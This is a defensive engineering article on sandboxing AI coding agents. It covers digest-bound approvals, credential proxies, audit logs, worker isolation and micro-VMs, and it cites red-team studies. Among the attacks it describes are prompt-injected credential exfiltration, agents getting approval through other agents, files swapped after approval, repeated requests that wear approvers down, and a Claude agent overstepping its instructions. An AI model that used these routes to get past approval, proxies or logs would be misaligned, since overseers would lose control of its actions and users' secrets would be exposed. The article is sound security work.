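| Time | Event | Approval for a path | Approval for a digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | The assistant asks to run the script | The executor notes the path | The executor makes a copy with digest `7c1e…` |
| 15:04 | Ines reads the script and approves | The path may run | `7c1e…` may run once before 15:14 |
| 15:05 | The assistant changes line 12 | Allowed | Allowed |
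| 15:06 | The assistant asks for the approved run | The new line 12 runs, although Ines never saw it | The executor refuses, because the script has changed |
| 15:09 | Ines approves the new version, and the assistant asks for the run | The script runs again | The new copy, `b30d…`, runs |
| 15:10 | The assistant asks for the same run again | The script runs a third time | The executor refuses, because the approval is used up |

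At 15:06, the executor compares the current script with its copy. It would run only the copy in any case, so safety doesn't depend on this comparison. The comparison helps when an honest assistant has since edited the script, because the newer version is presumably the intended one.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for business software. The system saves the complete call while it waits for approval and later resumes from the saved version, so the parameters can't change. The agent can do other work in the meantime.

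*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* shows that these steps are easy to miss. The first implementation computed a digest of the request but not of the file, so a file that the agent swapped after approval still ran. A later implementation accepted the same approval twice. The executor itself now marks an approval as used, because a separate reporting step could fail and leave the approval valid.

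Because the approval is marked as used before the run, Ines has to approve again if the executor crashes between the two, even though the script may never have started. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues treat approvals in Agenra like its send allowance, so a failed tool call still uses up an approval. In their design, an approval also doesn't override other limits. For the shop, a policy change at 15:03 that withdraws `run_script` should therefore stop the run even if Ines approves it at 15:04.

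The copy covers the whole project because the script may read other files there. It doesn't cover programs installed elsewhere on the machine, which the script could call, or the contents of the database, which could change how the script behaves. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found this limit in an approval token that records seven fields, including the session, the arguments and the expiry time. Checking these fields can't reveal what an approved command goes on to run. The script therefore needs its own sandbox, with access only to the test database.

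### When the reply gets lost

Allowing each request to be used only once makes legitimate retries difficult. Suppose the assistant sends a `push` as request number 40. The executor pushes the commit, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The agent process can't determine whether the push happened. If it sends a new request, the executor may push twice, and if it gives up, it may wrongly tell Ines that the push failed.

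The solution is for the agent process to send the same request again under the same number. The message around it has a new counter and tag, as every message must, but the request is still number 40. The executor keeps a table of the session's request numbers, each with the action's digest and the result:

| What the table holds for number 40 | What the executor does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Treats the request as new |
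| The same digest and a result | Returns the stored result without pushing |
| The same digest, still running | Replies that the push is in progress |
| A different digest | Refuses, because the number belongs to another action |
| The same digest, but a crash prevented a result | Finds out what happened before doing anything else |

The executor has to look up the number before it checks any approval. Otherwise it would refuse a retry of an approved action because the first attempt already used the approval. For the same reason, it should add the number to the table in the same transaction that marks the approval as used. A retry that returns a stored result shouldn't count towards the session's limit of five pushes. In MCP, a client may repeat a call under a new `id`, so the number would have to be one of the call's arguments.

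The last row is difficult because the push happens at the repository host, outside the executor's database, so no transaction can cover both. After a crash, the executor can check whether `fix-tests` on the host already points to the commit. Some actions leave nothing to check, such as an email sent through a server that keeps no record. In that case, the executor should report the outcome as unknown and let a person decide whether to retry, since a retry might send the email twice.

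### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

The digest gives no protection if the agent can supply the approval itself. Kodathala and colleagues require both that a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and that the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

Asking for approval in the agent's own chat window fails the first part because the answer passes through the agent process. Even an honest agent can accept an answer from the wrong person. In a red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues cite, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. The model shouldn't decide what counts as approval either. In *Separation of Duties*, one of three models instructed to require approval treated "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous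 operation.

In the shop, Ines can approve requests with a command run under her own account. The command connects to a second socket, which the `agent` account can't open, and the kernel identifies the caller to the executor as Ines. This works as long as no agent can run programs under her account. If Ines also uses a personal assistant that runs as her and reads her messages, a compromised test-repair agent could send her a message telling the assistant to approve the script. If the assistant did so, the executor would receive a valid approval from Ines's account.

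According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties*, people can't normally approve their own requests, but agents can by going through other agents. The executor should therefore accept approvals only through an account or device that no agent can use, including agents that seem unrelated to the task. A passkey on Ines's phone that signs the digest after she unlocks the phone would meet this condition. Kodathala and colleagues built such a system but found that the phone stopped no more attacks than a trusted dialog on the agent's own machine. However, they didn't test attacks that compromise that machine's display, which a phone would help against.

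Delegation can also make a request look approved when it isn't. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a sub-agent receives its parent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything the parent asks for looks like a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while it is still recognizable as the parent's own idea.

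### What the approver needs to see

A person approving a request can judge only what the screen shows. If the agent process writes the description shown there, a compromised agent can describe a harmless action and request a harmful one. The executor would then correctly bind the approval to the harmful request, even though the approver saw only the harmless description.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added a second recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the request when they read the agent's description of it, but refused it when they read a summary generated from the actual call. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time with the description and 98% with the summary. With the summary, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder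 text; excluding those refusals, the figure was about 2%. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't measure how often people would notice the second recipient.

For the shop, the executor could generate this summary from the stored action:

```text
RUN A SCRIPT                     session s-4f2a, for Ines
Script       tests/load_orders.sh   (38 lines, new today)
Arguments    --rows "500"
Access       test database: read and write
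             internet: none
Other files  2 changed since the last commit   [show]
Expires      10 minutes after approval

Agent's explanation (unverified)   [show]
```

The executor controls what access it grants, so it can report that access reliably. It can't determine what the script does, so Ines has to read the script itself, and the dialog should show her the copy, not the file in the project. The dialog should replace invisible characters with visible ones and mark how much text is missing from long values. The summary should list every recipient, account or path, because an attacker needs only one that the approver doesn't see.

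The agent's explanation can help Ines see why the assistant wants the run, but it may also persuade her to approve it. In a simulation, an approver that believed the agent's text whenever it was visible did no better with the generated summary than without it. Hiding the explanation at first, as in the example, is a reasonable compromise.

### Do people read the requests they approve?

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic links this rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The company then added a sandbox where commands can run without a permission prompt. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

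Neither the 93% approval rate nor the 84% figure measures how carefully users read the prompts. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who read every one carefully would also approve 93%. The approval rate shows that prompts seldom stop anything, but not how many of the approved requests should have been refused. The 84% figure, which comes from counting prompts among Anthropic's own staff, shows that a sandbox can remove most prompts. That is useful in itself, but it doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

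Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of attention, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

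These results are much better evidence that people click without reading, though they come from a company explaining why it was replacing the prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than Ines would. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% would overstate the effect of fatigue.

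The same article reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably about the approach, not about danger, but people evidently do consider a question when it concerns a whole piece of work. Following this idea, the shop settles edits and test runs by rule and asks Ines only about scripts that leave the test sandbox.

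A compromised agent could bring the fatigue back by asking repeatedly until Ines clicks "allow". Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven approval features where they could test for one. Their own system allows one open request per session, merges identical requests and locks the session out after three refusals. In simulations with an imperfect approver, repeated requests still succeeded about half the time, although that figure depends on how often the researchers assumed the approver would miss something.

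Another option is to have a model approve requests. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither can directly influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite a branch's history. A classifier like this could screen requests before they reach Ines, provided it runs on the executor's side and reads the stored action.

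### A log that an auditor can follow

Suppose the test database turns out to contain wrong orders a week later. An auditor needs to find out which script wrote them, what the script contained, who approved it and whether the approved version was the one that ran. Separate lists of approvals and commands can't answer the last question, so the executor's entries have to refer to each other:

```text
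000431  15:07:12  request   s-4f2a/34  run_script  digest b30d…
000432  15:07:12  decision  s-4f2a/34  ask         policy 5e11…
000433  15:09:03  approval  a-13       digest b30d…  by ines
000434  15:09:20  start     s-4f2a/35  digest b30d…  uses a-13
000435  15:09:26  result    s-4f2a/35  exit code 0   output 90fa…
```

The digest connects the approval to the run. The policy's hash shows which version of the rules applied, in case an administrator has changed them since. The executor also keeps the copied files and the summary it showed Ines for as long as it keeps the log, because the auditor can't work out what she approved from a digest alone. A `start` entry with no `result` points to a crash, and a `start` with no valid approval points to a fault in the executor.

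Anthropic warns that after a prompt injection, the log may show only a successful, authorized call. The shop's log should also record what the executor returned to the agent process. Then, if the assistant read a hostile line in a test log at 14:58 and wrote the script at 15:01, the auditor can at least see the order of events. The executor can't record what the assistant read from other sources.

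Keeping the log out of the agent's reach doesn't protect it against somebody else who gains access later. Each entry can include a value computed from the entry before it:

```text
c1 = HMAC(log_key, entry 1)
c2 = HMAC(log_key, c1 + entry 2)
c3 = HMAC(log_key, c2 + entry 3)
```

Changing or removing an earlier log entry breaks the chain from that point on, and repairing it requires the key. Cutting off the newest entries leaves a shorter but valid chain, so the executor should regularly send the latest chain value to another machine. That machine should also keep a copy of the log, because an attacker who compromises the executor would have the key. The program that reads the log must also report damaged lines. In *Separation of Duties*, that program skipped them silently, and only a separate check revealed that records were missing.

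## How can the agent use a password or key it never holds?

The shop's policy permits Ines's assistant to push to `fix-tests`, but the repository host accepts a push only with an access token. Other services require a password or an API key, a string that identifies the account a program is using. If the agent process holds such a secret, a compromised agent can send a copy to someone else, who can then call the service from another machine. The executor's policy, approvals and log don't cover those calls, because they never pass through the executor.

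### Secrets within the agent's reach

Developers usually keep secrets in environment variables and files. The kernel lets a process read its own environment and any file its account has permission to read, and commands that the agent starts normally inherit the same environment and file access. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents warns that even a read-only copy of a project can expose credentials. It lists files to keep away from the agent, such as `.env` files, stored Git passwords, cloud credentials and private keys. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, notes that the folder an agent is working in often contains API tokens.

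*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including credentials for GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Another agent's credentials were all in a file that every account on the machine could read.

A well-trained model may still give such a secret away. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and got the employee to run it in Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps and an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences target actions that the user didn't ask for, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have prevented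 this.

Pasting a key into the chat is even worse. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that the key can then end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's stored memory, generated code and error messages. An administrator should assume that a compromised agent has every secret in its process's environment, files or context.

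### What a credential proxy does

A *credential proxy* is a service outside the agent's sandbox that takes a request the agent sent without a secret, adds the secret, forwards the request and returns the reply. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that decides whether a request matches a known service, which header to write and what value to put there. Some programs won't start without a key, so the sandbox contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, which gives no access if stolen.

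The proxy must attach each secret only to requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise, a compromised agent could contact a site that repeats back the headers it receives, and read the key from the reply.

Kenney and colleagues tested for this in their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without supplying a credential. Three sites that echo request headers returned no key, and OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error. All 16 checks had the expected result. But the vendor's test was small and didn't cover redirects or an attacker taking over a service that the proxy is meant to send the key to.

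### The git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine in the cloud. When Anthropic launched it in October 2025, it described how a session can push code without the user's GitHub token:

1. The sandbox contains a *scoped credential*, which works only with Anthropic's proxy. The GitHub token stays outside.
2. When Claude runs `git push`, the Git program connects to the proxy and authenticates with the scoped credential.
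3. The proxy verifies the credential and then reads the Git operation itself to check, for example, that it pushes only to the configured branch.
4. If the operation is permitted, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The check in step 3 covers where the code will go. It doesn't establish whether the code is any good.

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a session can push only to its current working branch, but it can clone, fetch and work on pull requests without restriction. Requests to GitHub's API reach only the repositories attached to the session. If a script in the sandbox reads the variable that normally holds the GitHub token, it may find the text `proxy-injected` instead.

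Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can still access any repository that the user's GitHub account can see, presumably because the user can attach any of them. It recommends restricting the account on GitHub itself. Users can also undo the protection by putting their own token in the environment settings, since that token enters the virtual machine unchanged.

### The shop's push

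The shop's executor already keeps the repository token away from the agent process, because it carries out `push` itself. But it does so by running Git, and a malicious helper program that Git starts could read the token from the executor's account. The shop can reduce this risk by moving the token into a small credential proxy with its own account. A push then takes these steps:

1. The assistant requests a push to `fix-tests`. The executor checks that the latest tests passed and that no edit has followed them.
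2. The executor starts Git with a narrow credential for session `s-4f2a` and directs it to the proxy.
3. Git sends the proxy the credential, a list of branch updates and the new commits. Each update consists of a branch name, its old commit and its new commit.
4. The proxy looks up the credential and finds that it permits updates to `fix-tests` in the shop's repository until 18:00. It compares every update with that entry.
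5. The proxy replaces the narrow credential with the real token and forwards the push over an encrypted connection.

The proxy has to check the whole list, because a single push can update several branches:

| What the push contains | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| A new commit for `fix-tests` | Forwards it with the real token |
| New commits for `fix-tests` and `release` | Refuses the whole push |
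| An update that deletes `fix-tests` | Refuses it |
| A commit for `fix-tests` from a malicious helper program | Forwards it, since the branch is right |

In the last case, the helper program has bypassed the executor's check on the tests, and the proxy can't repeat that check without the executor's records. Even so, the damage is limited to one branch, and the program never obtains the real token.

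### Why a list of permitted destinations isn't enough

A simpler defence is to let the agent connect only to approved addresses. According to Anthropic, the network filter in Claude Code's sandbox restricts which domains a process may contact but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic. Such a filter can't detect whose account a request uses or what the request does.

Claude Cowork had this weakness when a user's files were sent out through Anthropic's own API. Hiding the user's credentials from the agent would not have helped, because the request used a key the attacker had supplied.

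Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic can revoke the session token without affecting the user's own credentials.

Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other API client. But the proxy then shares the virtual machine with the code it restricts, so a program that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it. A proxy on the host could also identify the virtual machine by the socket its requests arrive through. The shop's proxy runs outside the sandbox for this reason.

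Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header instead of rejecting a request that carries someone else's key. This is also safe, because an upload would go to the user's own account, but a rejection leaves a clearer sign of an attack in the log. Either way, the proxy has to check every place where a service accepts a key, which may include the web address or the request body as well as a header.

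Each entry on a list of permitted addresses therefore grants every function available there, unless a proxy narrows it. The grant for the shop's repository host could be wide or narrow:

| What the administrator permits | What a compromised agent can do there |
|---|---|
| Any request to the host | Use any account for which it has a credential, including an attacker's |
| Requests with the session's credential only | Whatever that credential allows |
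| Reading one repository and pushing to `fix-tests`, with that credential only | Read that repository and change one branch |

The default list of allowed domains for Claude Code on the web has more than 100 entries, mostly for package downloads and developer tools. Some cover whole cloud platforms, such as `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, where any customer can set up storage, so the list alone can't keep data inside the sandbox. Users can turn off general network access, but Claude Code still communicates with Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

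A sandbox can also be allowed to reach more addresses than an administrator listed. In April 2026, the company Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent and its sandbox. Pluto permitted one address and found six more in the sandbox's network token, including an error-reporting service and one of Anthropic's test servers.

To grant narrower access, the proxy has to check what each request does. An example in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* allows requests that read from GitHub's API (GET) and blocks those that change something (PUT, POST and DELETE). The log records the method, path and policy behind each refusal. The same rule may not suit GitHub's Git interface, because Git over HTTPS uses POST for fetching as well as pushing, so a proxy has to look at the path to tell them apart.

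### What theft of each credential would yield

A proxy can hold a long-lived key and attach it to each request. Nearly every service supports this, but the key often has broad rights and works until somebody replaces it.

In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock recommends short-lived tokens instead. He argues that long-lived keys were designed for software that runs for years, and that they remain in memory and logs long after an agent has finished. In his design, a broker issues a token when a task starts, and the token expires by the time the task ends. The token identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task, such as reading three database tables within ten minutes. Renewing the token can't add rights or extend the task's maximum lifetime.

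OAuth servers can issue such tokens through *token exchange*, in which a program trades one token for another with fewer rights. Macaroons are tokens whose rights the holder can reduce without contacting the server, but few services accept them. The broker still needs lasting authority to issue tokens, so the administrator has to protect the broker as carefully as a long-lived key.

Third, the proxy can sign each request with a key that it never sends. The service checks the signature, much as an SSH client checks a signature from OpenSSH's monitor. The signature should cover the request's arguments as well as its address. OAuth's DPoP proofs leave out the request body, so Silverlock requires the sending software to finalize a request's full contents before authorization and then send exactly that version.

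| Where the theft happens | Long-lived key behind a proxy | Short-lived token for one task | Signature by the proxy on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent process | No key, but use of the proxy during the session | The task's rights until the token expires, if the agent process holds it | No key, but signatures on permitted requests during the session |
| A log of outgoing requests | All the key's rights until somebody replaces it | The task's rights until the token expires | One request, which the thief may be able to repeat until the signature expires |
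| The proxy | The key | Every current token it holds | The signing key, unless separate hardware holds it |

A program can do a lot with a token even if it expires in ten minutes. Silverlock notes that an agent with a database connection and internet access can copy out a table before controls designed for human speed react. Binding the token to a key, as DPoP does, helps more if the key stays outside the agent process. Silverlock's design does this too, though he presents it as an architecture and reports no measurements.

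The shop can combine these methods. Its proxy should hold a token that covers only the shop's repository and expires with the task, and the agent process should hold no token.

### The proxy has to read encrypted traffic

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts requests between the program and the service. An ordinary proxy passes the encrypted bytes along, so it can't check the path or add a key. To do either, a credential proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the service's, reads and changes the request, and sends it to the service over a second encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox reject the proxy's certificate unless the administrator adds its *certificate authority*, the issuer of the certificate, to the list they trust.

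As a result, the proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts, including private data in the replies. If another company runs the proxy, that company can read the traffic. Pluto found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts all encrypted traffic leaving a Managed Agents sandbox. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key could also impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. The shop's administrator should therefore install the certificate only in the sandbox, not on Ines's own account.

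Some programs don't work well with a proxy. The built-in `fetch` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores the usual proxy settings by default. Bun, another JavaScript tool, has trouble downloading packages through the proxy for Claude Code on the web. Such failures are inconvenient, but letting the programs connect directly would be dangerous. To prevent this, Anthropic's guide suggests giving the sandbox no network, only a Unix domain socket that leads to the proxy. Managed Agents blocks direct connections with a firewall, and Pluto found no way around it after removing the proxy settings.

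Some setups avoid decryption. If an administrator can change the service address a program uses, the program can send unencrypted requests over a local channel to the proxy, which encrypts them before forwarding them. Claude Code supports this for its calls to the model. A typed operation such as `push` also avoids decryption, because the executor's side makes the authenticated request and the agent process never connects to the service.

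### A valuable target with many rules

A proxy that holds the secrets of many agents is an attractive target for attackers. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues cite this as a reason to plan for replacing keys, but note that the disclosure doesn't prove that anyone stole or used every secret.

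A new proxy is also more likely to contain mistakes than established software. Anthropic reports that the standard components of its sandboxes have been dependable, but that its custom proxy failed in Cowork. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests existing programs such as Envoy, a widely used proxy that can add credentials. Running a separate proxy for each project would keep a flaw in one proxy from exposing every key.

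Every service needs its own rule for where the key goes and which requests may use it. In one of Kenney and colleagues' two test connections, the vault put the key in a header, but the service, a source of economic data, needed it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key. A rule that matched too many addresses would have been more dangerous, because it could have sent the key to the wrong service. Databases and remote logins often don't use HTTP, so an HTTP proxy can't handle their passwords.

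When no rule exists for a service, users may put the key in the sandbox after all. Docker offers a setting that passes a real OAuth token into the sandbox, and Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* warns that an agent's interactive sign-in can write credentials there. On Claude Code's Pro and Max plans, users can store API keys outside Anthropic's sandbox, but the Team and Enterprise plans don't have this feature yet. If users on those plans put a key in an environment variable instead, everyone who uses that environment can read it. Administrators should therefore search their sandboxes for secrets even when they use a proxy.

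### What a compromised agent can still do

Pluto describes keeping credentials outside the sandbox as a change from "steal any token" to "misuse existing tool permissions". Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after introducing their vault, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The rating for sending a key to the wrong service fell from 20 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many rights, also 20 at first, fell only to 15. These ratings are the vendor's own judgement, but the difference makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do.

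In the shop, a compromised assistant can still push a back door to `fix-tests`, because the proxy attaches the real token to that push as it would to a legitimate one. But this access ends when the executor closes the session, whereas a stolen token could work for months.

A permitted action can also trigger actions that the policy doesn't mention. Claude Code on the web can reply to comments on a pull request under the user's GitHub name. Anthropic warns that in some repositories a comment starts automated jobs, including jobs that deploy infrastructure. If the shop's repository host deployed every branch automatically, an assistant allowed to push to `fix-tests` could also change the live shop. The administrator has to check what a push triggers before allowing the assistant to push.

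## What protects the system if the executor has a flaw or a permitted request does harm?

A sandboxed agent process can reach little besides the executor, so a flaw in the executor is its most promising way out. The executor parses every message the agent process sends, and it has the rights to change the project and start programs. An attacker who takes it over can bypass the policy. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) uses a July 2026 incident to show how hard powerful agents are to sandbox. The weak point was a service that OpenAI's agents had permission to reach, and the incident ended with a break-in at Hugging Face.

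Even a flawless executor can do harm by carrying out a request that the policy permits. For instance, the policy may allow the assistant to edit most files in the project, and a trusted program may later follow instructions in a file the assistant edited.

### Design rules for the deciding part

*The Rule Of 2*, from the browser project Chromium, limits developers to combining two of three things in their code, namely untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C, a mistake can let an attacker overwrite the program's memory. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, likens the rule to his own warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

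The executor needs privileges and can't avoid hostile input, so its builders should use a memory-safe language such as Go, Rust or Python. If part of it has to be in C, that part can parse messages in a separate process without privileges.

Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in logic. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine, controlled by a program on the host. The program is written in Go, a memory-safe language. It parses JSON strictly and accepts at most 1 MiB per message from the virtual machine's agent service. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, still produced nine findings, and Ghosh fixed them all.

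The part that makes the decisions should also contain little code. The implementation in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* has 1,635 lines of Python and a policy of 17 rules. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of Go, including about 10,750 in the daemon and the network proxy. It does much more, such as building disk images, but nobody can review that much code as thoroughly. Even a small program needs tests as well as review. Tests uncovered four defects in the *Separation of Duties* implementation, while design review uncovered none.

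The part that decides on requests should not contain a language model, because an attacker can influence the model's output. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps models and classifiers outside the trusted core for this reason. Fokou's OpenParallax instead settles most requests with fixed rules, examines others with a classifier, and has a second language model judge some of the rest. The engine loads the classifier's runtime library into its own process, so a bug in that library could expose the engine's rights. In the shop, a model running in a separate, unprivileged process could review requests, but its answer should only be able to make a decision stricter.

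The agent already can't write to the policy file. The executor's account shouldn't be able to either, so that an attacker who briefly controls the executor can't leave a weaker policy behind.

### A worker for each action

Much of the risk comes from the programs that carry out a request. `push` runs Git, `run_tests` runs code the assistant wrote, and `fetch_docs` uses an HTTP library to process a reply from an untrusted server. If they all run under the executor's account, a flaw in any of them can let an attacker do anything the executor is allowed to do.

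A second split avoids this. The executor only decides, and a short-lived *worker* process carries out the action with the rights for that action alone. A test run would go like this:

1. The executor checks the request, applies the policy and writes the log entry.
2. It asks a small launcher for a worker of the type "tests" and passes it a copy of the project.
3. The launcher creates a process under a separate account, applies the limits for that type, and only then starts `make`.
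4. The worker writes its output to a pipe. When it finishes or runs out of time, the launcher ends every process it started and deletes its temporary files.
5. The executor reads the output as untrusted data and sends the reply.

| Operation | What the worker receives | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| `edit_file` | One open file | Other files, the network |
| `run_tests` | A copy of the project and a private loopback | The real project, the executor's socket, the internet |
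| `push` | A copy of the commits and a connection to the credential proxy | The repository token, the real project |
| `fetch_docs` | One connection to an address the executor has checked | The project, any other address |

The edit gains least, since replacing lines in an open file takes little code. Git and the test run gain most.

The administrator fixes the worker types in advance, so an attacker who takes over the executor could start workers in violation of the policy but couldn't create a new type with access to both the project and the open internet.

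One task can also pass through several workers. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that connects confined commands with pipes. One command can read private data without network access, while another uses the network and gets only what arrives through the pipe. Sandlock limits what each command can reach but doesn't check what passes between them, so a compromised first command can still send harmful data to the second.

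### What still holds after a kernel flaw

The operating system or a virtual machine has to enforce a worker's limits. NVIDIA points out that an application can check a tool call before it starts but can't control the programs that the call then launches. In the *Separation of Duties* tests, adding an operating-system sandbox cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.8% to 7.7%.

On Linux, a system-call filter (seccomp) blocks chosen requests to the kernel, and Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process may use. A container gives the processes inside it their own view of files, processes and the network. All three depend on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat them.

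gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the worker and the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or micro-VM, has a complete Linux kernel of its own. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and has to break the software that runs it as well.

| Limit on the worker | What an attacker with a Linux kernel flaw can reach | Approximate start-up time |
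|---|---|---|
| seccomp and Landlock, through Sandlock | The host, unless the filter blocks the faulty call | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap, a light sandbox | The host, unless a filter blocks the faulty call | 30 ms |
| Docker container | The host, unless a filter blocks the faulty call | 300 ms |
| gVisor | The host, but only after breaking gVisor's kernel | 200 ms |
| Firecracker micro-VM | The virtual machine only | 100 ms |

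The times come from Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock and measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves. Ghosh puts Firecracker's start-up time somewhat higher, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. None of the figures includes downloading or preparing a disk image. gVisor also slows running programs, and Maiti reports an overhead of 2 to 5 ms for each new connection and 20 to 40% for sequential file reads.

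Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend micro-VMs where hostile customers share a machine. *Tide* (2026), a study of memory use in such systems, reports that hosted agent platforms now generally choose micro-VMs for the same reason.

For the shop, a filter and Landlock suit the worker that edits a file, because a few milliseconds matter when an assistant makes many small edits. The tests should run in a micro-VM, because they run code that a compromised agent may have written and they take seconds anyway.

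A virtual machine makes monitoring harder. Companies that used Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Moving the executor away from the agent's kernel

If the agent process exploits the kernel it shares with the executor, it could read the executor's memory and rewrite its log, and a worker's micro-VM wouldn't prevent this. The simplest remedy is to run the agent process in a virtual machine and leave the executor outside it.

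*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) goes further and gives each side a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine can exchange data with the outside only through a socket device and a file system. The deciding side serves both, so even an agent that controls its own kernel has to send its file and network requests through these two channels.

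Airlock also protects the log if an attacker later takes over the deciding side. Before opening a new HTTPS connection, it sends a record to an append-only ledger on another system. The attacker can't erase that record, though the ledger may be missing file accesses from the last few seconds.

The side that decides on requests still includes a whole Linux kernel and must handle hostile requests correctly, so the rules about code size and parsing still apply. Abdollahi and colleagues also do not address denial of service or misuse of permitted services. No commercial processor had the Arm feature they needed, so they tested on an emulator and a development board. An ordinary virtual machine is the practical choice for the shop, whose administrator trusts the host.

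### What the executor sends back

Results travel from the executor to the agent process, then to the model and often to a person. A test log can contain instructions for the model, a password that some program printed, or text that misleads Ines. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' stored memory, treats all tool output as attacker-controlled, including error messages. An error message may quote a file name that a stranger chose.

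| Problem in the result | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Return numbers and fixed codes where possible, and scan the remaining text | Instructions in necessary free text that the scanner misses |
| A secret | Remove known secrets in their common encodings | Unknown secrets and unusual encodings |
| Text that misleads a person | Make control characters visible and show where the text came from | A plausible lie in plain words |
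| Too much text | Cap the size and state how much is missing | An instruction within the cap |

Tracekit Box shows how much work it takes to implement the second row. Its proxy looks for each secret in plain, percent-encoded, JSON-escaped, hexadecimal and base64 form, in both headers and bodies. It asks services for uncompressed replies so that it can search them, and refuses partial replies from services that receive the secret. The filter would still miss a secret that a service returned backwards. The executor should therefore avoid sending secrets to services that might repeat them, and treat the filter as a second defence.

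Anthropic uses a classifier to scan tool results for instructions, and says the classifier can be a small, fast model. The scan adds delay and misses some attacks.

The executor can also label a result, for instance as "untrusted test output". The label may help the model, but the model may also ignore it, because it is only more text in the context. Rules on the executor's side can use labels more reliably, but only for data the executor still controls. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own labels, which don't follow the text when an agent reads it and then puts it in the arguments of a later call.

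Passing a result through a sub-agent doesn't make it safe. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that an injection gains influence if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than the original source.

### Files that a program obeys later

If the assistant adds a task to `.vscode/tasks.json`, a settings file for Ines's code editor, the executor treats it as a harmless edit inside the project. When Ines later opens the project, the editor runs the task under her account, outside every sandbox.

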